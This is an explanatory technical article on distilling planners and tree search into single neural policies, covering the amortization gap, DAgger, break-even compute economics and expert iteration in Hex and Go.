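# Distilling search and evaluation into a single neural policy

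## Planners, evaluators and amortized policies

Many computer systems choose what to do by search. A chess program examines sequences of legal moves and scores the positions they lead to. A robot controller simulates its next movements under many joint torques and keeps the torques that score best. Some language-model systems write dozens of answers to one question and return the answer that a second model rates highest. Search-and-evaluator systems like these generate candidate actions or plans at the moment of use, score them with a separate evaluator that contains the system's objective, and pick the best.

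Search is slow and repeats much of the same work in similar situations, so engineers often train a neural network to reproduce the search's choices. Researchers call this distillation, with the search as teacher and the network as student. The trained network is a policy, meaning a mapping from a situation to an action or to a probability for each action, and it produces its output in one pass that takes little compute. After training, the network chooses actions without the evaluator. Distillation may lose some of the search's performance. It may also lose the separate objective, which people could read and change by editing one component.

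### The parts of a planner

A search-and-evaluator system has four parts. A candidate generator proposes actions or plans, and a model of consequences predicts the outcome of each. An evaluator scores these outcomes, and a selection rule picks a candidate, usually the one with the highest score. Some evaluators are hand-written, such as a cost function or the rules that define a win. Others are learned, such as a value network, which estimates future success from the current state, or a reward model, which predicts human ratings.

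Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, built a planner to control simulated robots. A proposal policy suggested actions, a dynamics model predicted the next state, and a known reward function scored the result. An optional value network estimated the reward beyond the planner's short horizon. The system carried out the first action of the chosen plan and then planned again, an approach called model predictive control.

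Such a system needs good candidates as well as a good evaluator. Byravan and colleagues gave one version the exact simulator as its model and the true reward as its evaluator, but drew its candidates from an uninformed Gaussian distribution. On forward walking, it scored 780 with a four-legged "ant", where a near-optimal score is about 1,580. With a 20-joint humanoid, it scored 13 out of roughly 480. The space of possible movements was so large that random sampling rarely gave the planner a good candidate to select.

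### Direct and amortized optimization

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the problem that a planner solves as

y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x),

where x is the context (the robot's state, say), y is a possible solution (the torques to apply) and f is the objective. A direct optimizer solves this problem afresh each time a new x arrives. An amortized optimizer learns the mapping from x to y*(x) out of many solved cases and afterwards only evaluates what it has learned. The word comes from accounting: the training cost spreads over all later uses.

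The terms grew up in Bayesian statistics, where the task is to approximate the distribution of an unobserved quantity z given a data point x. Direct optimization searches for the best parameters θ of an approximating distribution q, separately for each data point:

θ*(x) = argmin_θ KL[ q_θ(z) ‖ p(z | x) ].

KL here is a measure of mismatch between distributions, defined below. Amortized optimization instead adjusts the parameters φ of a function f_φ that predicts θ from x, across a whole dataset D of data points and their solutions:

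φ* = argmin_φ E_{(x, θ*) ∼ D} [ L(θ*, f_φ(x)) ],

with L a loss that penalizes wrong predictions. The two formulas minimize over different things. More computation moves a direct optimizer toward the true optimum of its objective. It moves an amortized optimizer toward the best available description of its training data, and some writers on AI safety expect steadier behavior from amortized systems for that reason.

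Many methods used in practice fall between these extremes. In Amos's terms, a fully amortized model maps the context to a solution without accessing the objective. A semi-amortized model does access it, typically to improve a first guess over several steps. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, built both kinds for simulated robots. Their direct policy computes the parameters λ of an action distribution from the state s alone, as λ ← f(s). Their iterative policy runs the update λ ← f(s, λ, ∇J) several times, where ∇J is the gradient of the objective at the current guess. If J changes, the iterative policy can respond because its gradient input changes too, while the direct policy has no input that reflects the new objective.

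A fully amortized model can lack the objective in training too. Amos distinguishes objective-based training, which adjusts the network until its own outputs score well under the objective f, from regression, which fits the network to solutions a solver has already found. Distilling a planner is regression, and in control it is called behavioral cloning. The cloning loss includes only the planner's actions, and Amos warns that behavioral cloning does not assume any knowledge of the cost the expert was minimizing.

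### KL divergence and the amortization gap

When teacher and student both assign probabilities to actions, the usual training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher is a planner that puts probability 0.9 on turning left and 0.1 on turning right, while the student gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence from teacher to student is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the roles gives about 0.51, so the order matters. With the teacher's distribution first, the loss grows steeply when the student gives low probability to an action the teacher favors, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's recorded actions. Byravan and colleagues train their policy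 this way. The divergence also serves as a penalty or limit that keeps a policy close to a reference policy during further training.

A low imitation loss does not guarantee a good score on the original objective. Amos points out that squared-error regression gives the same loss to two wrong answers equally far from the right one, even if one barely lowers the score and the other lowers it drastically. A separate measure is therefore needed. The amortization gap is how much worse the distilled policy scores on the original objective than the search it imitates.

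The term "amortization gap" comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). A variational autoencoder learns to generate images from short codes, and its encoder network predicts a distribution over the codes that could have produced a given image. Cremer and colleagues compared this prediction with a distribution optimized for each image individually. With a simple Gaussian family, amortization accounted for 1.34 of the 2.77 nats (units of log-probability) lost on handwritten digits, and for 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified set of photographs. The rest came from the limits of the Gaussian family. On pictures of clothing, a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

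For control, Marino and colleagues define the gap against the best policy in the same parametric class. This is a stricter baseline than the search that served as teacher, because a student can match a weak planner exactly and still be far from optimal. They found that the shortfall of direct policies only slightly affected evaluation scores, though it hampered exploration during training.

Byravan and colleagues report distilling their planner into a policy "without any loss of performance". Policies that learned from the planner's data by reinforcement learning alone did not perform reliably once the planner was switched off, so the researchers had to add a cloning term. The successful policy therefore learned from both the planner's actions and the reward. This is good evidence that a distilled policy can match its planner, but weaker evidence that imitation alone is enough.

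### Why imitating a planner is harder than prediction

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A policy can break this assumption because its actions determine its next inputs. For example, a small steering error brings a car closer to the edge of the road. The teacher never drove there, so the training data contain no correct answers for that position, and the next error is likely to be larger.

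Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the consequence as a bound. Let a task last T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each, and let J be the expected total cost. If the student departs from the teacher with probability ε per step, measured on states that the teacher visits, then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

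One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that may remain afterward. The policy can err at every remaining step because accuracy on the teacher's states doesn't guarantee accuracy on other states. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so a better proof can't remove it in general.

The outlook improves if the student is accurate on the states that it reaches itself. Suppose that its error rate there is ε, and that a single wrong action, with the teacher in charge from then on, adds at most u to the remaining cost. Then

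J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε.

For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the quadratic bound allows 10 units of extra cost, while the linear bound with u = 3 allows 0.3. The number u reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. It stays small if the teacher could steer the car back to the road within a few steps. If the car has gone over a cliff, u can approach T, and the linear bound then loses its advantage over the quadratic one.

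Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on trajectories produced by the teacher. The student then acts, and the teacher labels every state the student reached with the action the teacher would have chosen there. These pairs join the dataset, the student retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the teacher may take over a fraction of the actions, so that a weak student does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies a linear bound of the form uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the student being able to achieve a low loss on those states, and that it does not ensure performance from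 a finite amount of data.

A planner suits the role of DAgger's teacher because it can be run from any state and, unlike a human expert, doesn't tire of labeling. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues distilled a near-optimal planner for the video game Super Mario Bros. that had full access to the game's internal state. The student was four linear classifiers, one per button, that used features of the screen. Plain imitation stopped improving with more data because Mario would get stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its trajectories held no examples of how to get free. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training set, and the student's average distance rose to about 3,000 units per stage, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

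Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning a deterministic teacher with the logarithmic loss achieves linear dependence on the horizon, without querying the teacher on states the student visits. The result requires that the student share its parameters across time steps and be able to represent the teacher exactly. Under those conditions, interactive labeling cannot do better in general without further assumptions. The Mario student did not meet the representation condition, because it received screen features, while the planner had access to the game's internal state and simulated the future.

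Other results point toward greater difficulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, as in robotics, a smooth deterministic student can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can reduce it. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher that errs at random with probability η at each step, roughly as many planners with limited computation do. The number of recorded trajectories a student needs to match the error-free version of that teacher, using those trajectories alone, grows roughly as (1 − η)^−T over T steps. At 5% noise over 100 steps, that factor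 is about 170. If the student can query the same noisy teacher on its own states, the requirement grows only polynomially.

DAgger remains in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that repair software over many turns, with a larger model as the teacher. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real software issues, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above those of the best competing training method.

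### Inspectable and editable objectives

An objective is inspectable if it sits in an identifiable part of the system where people can read or query it. It is editable if people can replace it without retraining the rest of the system and can predict how behavior will change. A hand-written cost function is usually both. A reward model is inspectable mainly through queries, since its weights mean little to a reader but anyone can submit an outcome and see the score.

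A separate evaluator does not guarantee either property. A value network estimates future reward under the old reward function, so a planner that relies on one keeps optimizing part of the old objective after an engineer rewrites the reward. Predictability can also fail because strong optimizers exploit errors in what they optimize. Marino and colleagues saw this in their iterative policies, which inflated the value estimates more than direct policies did until the researchers penalized uncertain estimates more heavily.

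A system with one number for a state shows what distillation does to an editable objective. Let x be the distance of a cart from its target and u the push applied at each step, so that

x' = x + u,

and let the cost be x² + r·u², summed over all future steps. The weight r sets the price of effort. This is a linear system with quadratic cost, a class of problem that control engineers can solve exactly.

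The lowest achievable cost from x has the form p·x² for some number p. The best push minimizes the immediate cost plus the cost of continuing from the next state, r·u² + p(x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −[p/(r + p)]·x. Substituting this back yields p² = p + r, hence

p = (1 + √(1 + 4r)) / 2, and the best rule simplifies to u = −x/p.

For r = 1, p is 1.618 and the rule is u = −0.618x. From a distance of 1, the cart moves to 0.382, then 0.146, then 0.056. For r = 10, p is 3.70 and the rule is u = −0.270x, so the cart moves more slowly, to 0.730, then 0.533, then 0.389. A planner that takes r as a setting switches between these behaviors as soon as someone changes r.

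Now distill the planner at r = 1 into a network with a single weight. Perfect training gives the weight −0.618. Imperfect training costs little: a weight of −0.568 raises the total from 1.618 to 1.626 per unit of squared starting distance, an amortization gap of half a percent. Then the price of effort rises to 10. The network has no input for r, and it keeps pushing at 0.618. Any fixed rule u = −kx costs

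(1 + r·k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

per unit of squared starting distance. With k = 0.618 and r = 10 this comes to 5.64, of which 4.47 pays for effort. The optimum is 3.70, so the stale policy pays 52% too much. Even a student with no amortization gap at all would pay it, because the gap describes performance on the objective in force during training and carries no information about the cost of changing that objective.

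Restoring some access to the objective recovers most of the lost performance. We can compute the stale rule's cost under r = 10, then choose at each state the push that would be best if the stale rule were used from the next step on. This gives k = 0.361 and a total cost of 3.89. A second round comes within 0.1% of the optimum. A semi-amortized controller similarly takes the learned rule as a starting guess and refines it.

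Engineers could instead keep the controller fully amortized and supply r as a second input, training it on planner solutions for many values of r. They could then adjust the penalty on effort again, within the range covered in training. Other changes, such as adding a penalty on sudden reversals, would still require new planner solutions and retraining.

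## When it pays to move computation from use to training

Distillation requires a large amount of computation before the policy's first use, both to generate the planner's solutions and to train the policy on them. It saves computation overall only if people use the policy often enough for the savings from each use to add up to more than that initial amount.

### The break-even formula

Let C be the one-time cost of distillation, s the cost of one search and p the cost of one decision by the policy. After N decisions, searching every time has cost N·s, while distilling has cost C + N·p. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even number of uses,

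N* = C / (s − p).

Below N* search is cheaper, and above it the policy is. If p is as large as s, the policy never pays for itself.

The chess dataset of Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, shows how large N* can be. The researchers distilled Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and gave the engine 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position. This labeling took about 8,864 days of engine time, or 766 million seconds. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the engine needs about 1.5 seconds to choose a move this way. Even if training and running the network cost nothing, the labels alone break even only after

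766,000,000 / 1.5 ≈ 510 million moves.

At 40 moves a game, one player would need almost 13 million games to make that many moves. The true break-even point is higher because the network also has to evaluate every legal move, so p is not negligible. The network also plays worse than its teacher, and a shorter search might match its strength, which would reduce the computation saved per move. Ruoss and colleagues set computational efficiency aside because they wanted to know how closely a network without search could approach an engine's playing strength.

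The result of 510 million is close to the number of labeled positions, and the formula explains why. If D training examples each require one search, and training itself costs C_train, then

N* = (D·s + C_train) / (s − p) ≥ D.

The numerator is at least D·s and the denominator is at most s. With one teacher call per training example, the policy must therefore be used at least as many times as there are training examples to break even.

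Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a small example with real prices in *Inference-Time Distillation*. They recorded 500 runs of a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on text-based household tasks. A cheaper model then received the most similar recorded steps in its prompt. This method changes no weights, but the break-even calculation is the same as for training. The recordings cost $29.50, or 5.9 cents each, and the cheaper system cost 2.4 cents per task. The saving of 3.5 cents per task covered the cost of the recordings after 843 tasks. Breaking even took more than 500 tasks because the cheaper system still cost 41% as much per task as Sonnet.

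Engineers can get below this bound if they don't have to run a new search for every label. The recorded decisions of a planner already in use can serve as labels without any extra search. These records cover only the states the planner reached, so a method like DAgger must still run searches to label the states the student reaches. One search can also yield several training examples.

The formula treats the policy and the search as equally good. If the policy's weaker decisions lose value worth g per use, the saving falls to s − p − g, and a policy with a large amortization gap may never break even. For example, in a study of distillation from one language model to another, *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured 0.27 joules per token for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.68 for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that difference, the smaller model would offset each extra kilowatt-hour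 of training after about 8.8 million tokens. But the distilled small model reached a quality score of only 0.70, against 0.90 for a larger model trained normally. It could not replace the larger model at equal quality, so the calculated saving did not apply.

### Deadlines

Using more processors can reduce latency, the delay between a request and its answer, without reducing total processor time. Stockfish could divide the 30 legal moves in a position among 30 processors and finish in 50 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. Similarly, a thousand processors could complete the whole labeling job in about nine days.

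A deadline can rule out search at run time, even if electricity is free. Suppose a robot needs new torques every 10 milliseconds, but its planner takes 100 milliseconds to compute them. Engineers could cut the search short and accept worse decisions, or they could run the full search in advance on many example states and distill the results into a network that answers in time. The network may be worth training even if the robot makes far fewer than N* decisions, because the full search is too slow to use on the robot. This is a major reason for replacing run-time optimizers in robotics with networks.

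### Exchanging training for search

Engineers can also train a network for longer and search less, without giving up search entirely. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a rhombic board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method that trains a network on games it plays against itself with the help of a tree search. The experiments covered about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones tested the trained networks with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about fifteen, until the tree had only one node and there was no search left to remove.

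The rate is given in multiples, so whether the trade reduces total compute also depends on the absolute amounts. If training originally takes T units of compute and one move takes S, tenfold training adds 9T and reduces the compute per move to S/15, which saves 14S/15. The savings equal the added training compute after about 9.6·T/S moves. If the original training used a billion times as much compute as one move, that would take 9.6 billion moves.

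The same rate implies a best division of compute, if it holds over the whole range. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, search compute per move falls in proportion to T^−1.18. Minimizing the total T + N·S then gives

T = 1.18·N·S,

which puts about 54% of all compute into training and 46% into play. If the expected number of moves rises a hundredfold, the cheapest plan uses 8.3 times as much training compute and about one-twelfth as much search per move. Heavy use thus favors moving computation into training, but gradually.

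Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute in search than in training, and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training must optimize over the whole distribution of positions. The exact rate may not carry over to other games. Hex has simple rules, and on a 9×9 board Jones could train a network to nearly perfect play in about three hours on one graphics card.

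### What use costs in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI spent more than $8 billion in 2025 on inference, the computation that produces its language models' answers, according to figures collected in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). About $4.5 billion of this served paying users. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and R&D. This resembles the best split for Hex, but the two aren't directly comparable because research compute includes failed experiments and work on future models.

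Anthropic spent a larger share on development. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that it spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of which was estimated to serve customers. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

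Additional computing capacity can cost more than average. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and attributed it mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. A distilled model that frees some capacity may save such a company more than the average price of that capacity.

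None of these totals separates reasoning from other output, but user prices give some indication of what reasoning costs. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the company's service, which connects customers to models from many developers. Users paid 28 times as much for an average output token as for a cached input token, one the provider had stored from an earlier request. Providers generally bill written reasoning as output, so reasoning is expensive per token.

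The share of a request's cost that comes from reasoning tokens depends on the task. In October 2026, an average request from an automated agent contained 86,200 tokens, about 99% of them input, because agents reread their instructions and earlier results at each step. If all the input was cached, output accounted for about 22% of the price, so removing every reasoning token would save at most that much. The saving could be far larger for a short question that leads to pages of reasoning, and training the reasoning into the weights is most useful there.

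Prices also change during the life of a model. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models. If labels and later searches become cheaper by the same factor, N* stays the same. But a team that paid for its labels before such a fall would need about six times as many uses to recover the money.

A distilled model has to reach N* before a better model replaces it, and that may not take long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before its release, though that spending covered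 much more than distillation. On a much smaller scale, *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a one-time search, guided by a large model, for a good configuration of an assistant that runs on a personal device. The search cost $15.60 and did not pay for itself in deployments shorter than about a month.

### When to keep searching

Frequent, similar decisions favor distillation, as do tight deadlines and an objective that stays fixed. Search is better when decisions are rare or unusual, mistakes have serious consequences, or the objective changes often.

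The strongest chess engines still search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero combine search with a neural network that estimates the value of positions, so part of the computation is done in training and the rest during play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Hex on a 13×13 board, a trained policy with search won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same policy without it. However, the policy was weak, losing every game to a programmed heuristic, and search may add less to a stronger network.

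Reasoning models have also increased the computation needed during use, because they write intermediate steps before answering. Some systems add an evaluator that triggers revisions. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) measured how much such revisions improve accuracy. Four rounds raised it from 60.3% to 68.8%, using about 4.2 times the compute. The first round produced more than half of the gain. The third round reduced accuracy slightly, because it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

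The four rounds of revision account for 76% of the cost of a full run and add 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, so they are worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 0.76/0.085, or about nine, times the cost of a full run. If a run costs one dollar, a casual question may not justify the revisions, but a medical or engineering decision easily could. A distilled model might provide the same accuracy for less money, but only if enough similar questions follow to recover the cost of training it.

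Similarity matters because a network can reuse only what its training cases have in common with new ones. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) compares reasoning during each task with using rules that a model extracts once from many recorded tasks and stores as text. When every task depended on the same knowledge, such as the correct commands for heating or cleaning an object, the stored rules could outperform fresh reasoning. A rule drawn from 50 tasks was more reliable than reasoning that the model had to get right each time. When a problem depends on unusual details, there is less to reuse, and search can work on those details directly.

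Engineers can combine the two by sending only difficult cases to the expensive system. Sarukkai and colleagues sampled three actions from the cheaper model at each step and called the teacher if they disagreed. On the household tasks the combination solved 96%, compared with 89% for the teacher alone. On a harder set of tasks involving several software applications, it cost 3.5 times less than the teacher but kept only 79% of its accuracy. If a fraction d of decisions still goes to search, each decision costs p + d·s on average, and the break-even point becomes

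N* = C / [(1 − d)·s − p].

Falling back more often may protect quality, but it also delays the point at which distillation pays.

If the objective changes and the policy has no input for the change, the policy needs new labels and new training. N* therefore applies to each version of the objective separately. A company that rewrites its cost function every month has only one month of use to recover C, even if the product stays in service for years.

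## Expert iteration

A distilled policy can guide the search that produced its training data. The policy directs the search toward promising moves, the stronger search produces better training data, and the next network trained on that data predicts better moves. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this loop expert iteration. In the paper, the expert is a Monte Carlo tree search and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to play Hex.

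### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by simulating many games from the current position, running more simulations of the moves that have done well so far. It stores the results in a tree, with the current position at the root and one edge for each move. For each position s and move a, it records n(s,a), the number of simulations that passed through that edge, and r(s,a), their total reward. Each simulation has four steps.

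The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

UCT(s,a) = r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a)),

where n(s) counts all visits to the position and c is a constant. The first term is the move's average reward. The second is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. If a position has 1,000 visits, a move with 100 of them gets a bonus of 0.26c, while a move with 10 gets 0.83c.

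Selection continues until a move leads to a position outside the tree. The program adds that position as a new node (expansion) and evaluates it. The classic method is a rollout, which plays random moves for both sides until the game ends and uses the final result. Later programs use a value network instead. In the backup step, the program adds the result to the totals of every edge on the path, which changes the scores used in the next selection.

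After the last simulation, the program plays the most visited move. Anthony and colleagues used 10,000 simulations per move, with random rollouts, on a 9×9 board.

### The loop

Expert iteration repeats four steps after a short setup:

1. Start with an initial policy and build the first expert, a search that may use this policy.
2. Let the current apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from its games.
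3. Run the expert on each position and record its answer as a training target.
4. Train a new apprentice on these pairs of positions and targets.
5. Build a new expert that uses the new apprentice, and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary imitation learning on positions that the student reaches. Step 5 is new. Anthony and colleagues note that the algorithm reduces to DAgger if it keeps all the data from earlier rounds and does not improve the expert.

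Two gaps determine how fast the loop improves. The first is between the apprentice and the expert built from it, and it limits how much the next apprentice can gain by imitation. If the search barely improves on its network, there is little to distill. The second is between the expert and the apprentice trained on its moves, and it is the amortization gap of that round. If the network is too small to represent the search's choices, the improvement is lost.

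To build the new expert, Anthony and colleagues added a term to the selection formula:

UCT(s,a) + w·π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

Here π̂(a|s) is the probability the apprentice assigns to move a in state s, and the weight w is 100. A move with probability 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which is far larger than any average reward. After 999 visits, the bonus has fallen to 0.05. The apprentice's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the simulation results gradually outweigh them.

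### Chosen moves and visit counts

The search returns more than a move, so there is a choice of training target. The simplest target is the move it selected, a*. With π as the network's policy, the loss is

L_chosen = −log π(a*|s).

The alternative is to match the whole distribution of visits at the root:

L_visits = −Σ_a [n(s,a)/n(s)]·log π(a|s).

Suppose the search gives 50% of its visits to move A, 48% to B and 2% to C. One student gives these moves probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88. The first student gives the highest probability to a move about as good as the best one, while the second gives it to a move that the search rarely visited. The chosen-move loss is 2.30 for both students, but the visit-count loss is 1.29 for the first and 3.03 for the second.

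Visit counts make the loss sensitive to how bad a mistake is, so a network with limited capacity can give up accuracy where two moves are nearly equal. The counts measure this only indirectly, because they record how often the search explored each move, not how much each move would lose. They also contain information about moves the search did not choose, which is useful when the network guides later searches.

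### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues first tested imitation without the loop. They labeled 100,000 Hex positions with the 10,000-simulation search, taking only one position from each game so that the examples would be independent. A network trained on the search's chosen moves failed to predict its move in 47.0% of positions, and one trained on its visit counts in 47.7%. Yet the second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Since the two networks made almost the same number of errors, the second network's errors were probably less serious.

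Three rounds of DAgger, each with 100,000 more positions, added another 120 Elo. The final network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it was trained to imitate, a margin that chance could explain. A single pass through the network therefore matched 10,000 simulated games per move. That search was fairly weak, however, because it evaluated positions by random play.

The network then guided the search, which won 97% of games against plain search. In NIPS's published reviews of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), one reviewer asked whether both searches ran the same number of simulations, which would favor the guided search because each of its simulations takes longer. According to the final paper, the network made the search about two times slower, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original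 number. Extra time could therefore account for only a small part of the 97%.

Anthony and colleagues then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely after wins and less likely after losses, without any search. Both methods started from the best imitation network. Over five training runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks from the same number of network evaluations, and it improved more steadily. Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so doesn't fit its plans to one current opponent. Updating the expert often, with small batches of new data, worked better than updating it in three large rounds.

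"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" later added a value network to the expert. Training it on the expert's own games would have taken too much computation, so it was trained on the results of games played by the apprentice, which moves much faster. The better expert soon led to better apprentices, and late apprentices playing without search comfortably beat early experts that used it.

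The final search played MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The learned system's search won 75.3% of games when both sides used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex contains hand-written theorem-proving code for Hex, whereas the learned system began with only the rules. A stronger version, MoHex 2.0, was not available for the test. These matches measure the network and search together, so they don't show how well the network plays alone.

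### AlphaGo Zero's training loss

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for the game of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which has one network with two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability p for each move, and the value head gives a forecast v of the result between −1 and 1. One loss trains both:

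l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a)·log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the forecast with z, the actual result of the self-play game. The second is the visit-count loss, where π(a) is the fraction of the search's visits that went to move a. This loss differs from KL(π ‖ p) only by an amount that does not depend on the network. The third term penalizes large weights θ, which reduces overfitting.

AlphaGo Zero uses search to choose both sides' moves in the games that supply z, so its value head learns to predict the results of play with search. This makes the value estimates more accurate than training on the apprentice's games would, but it takes much more computation. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much training computation as they did. In its first run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move.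 It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues also found that combining the policy and value networks into one slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction but made the complete player about 600 Elo stronger, partly because the shared network evaluated positions better.

AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts. Its search evaluates new positions with the value head and selects the move with the highest

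Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N / (1 + n(s,a)),

where Q is the average value found so far, P is the policy head's probability, called the prior, and N is the total number of visits to moves from s.

### From prior to new policy in one position

Suppose a position has three moves, and the network's prior is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. For simplicity, assume every simulation of a move returns the same value: 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. Let c be 1, and let Q be zero for unvisited moves.

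All scores start at zero, so we break the tie by giving the first simulation to A, the move with the highest prior. The scores are then 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, so A gets the second simulation too. That lowers A's score to 0.38 while B's rises to 0.42, so the third simulation goes to B and returns its value of 0.5. B also gets the next five. After 16 simulations, A has 4 visits, B has 12 and C has none.

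| Move | Prior | Value | Visits | Visit policy | Exact policy, 16 simulations | Exact policy, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.257 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.689 | 0.955 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.054 | 0.008 |

The average value of a move is 0.23 when it is drawn from the prior and 0.40 when it is drawn from the visit counts. Training the network toward the visit counts improves its policy in this position even when no search is run, and the next search starts from the improved prior.

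In this example, a network that copied the target perfectly would give C a prior of zero, and the formula would never select C again, even if C were the best move in a later evaluation. AlphaGo Zero prevents this by mixing random noise into the prior at the root. The Hex program needed noise less because its exploration bonus made it try every root move at least once.

### Tree search as regularized policy optimization

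The last two columns of the table come from a result by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σ_a y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(P ‖ y), with λ = c·√N / (k + N),

where k is the number of legal moves. The first term rewards moves with high estimated values. The second penalizes a policy for moving away from the prior. As the number of simulations grows, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the estimated values count for more and the prior for less. In the example, λ falls from 0.21 at 16 simulations to 0.025 at 1,600, and B's share rises from 69% to 96%.

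Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Increasing y(a) slightly changes the objective at the rate

Q(a) + λ·P(a)/y(a).

This is essentially the selection score, with the share of visits in place of y(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest. At the optimum no shift of probability can help, so all the scores must be equal. If u is this common score, then

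y(a) = λ·P(a) / (u − Q(a)),

and u is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores after 16 simulations in the example are already 0.58 for A and 0.59 for B. C's score is still only 0.40, because the search has not tried it and its bonus is growing slowly.

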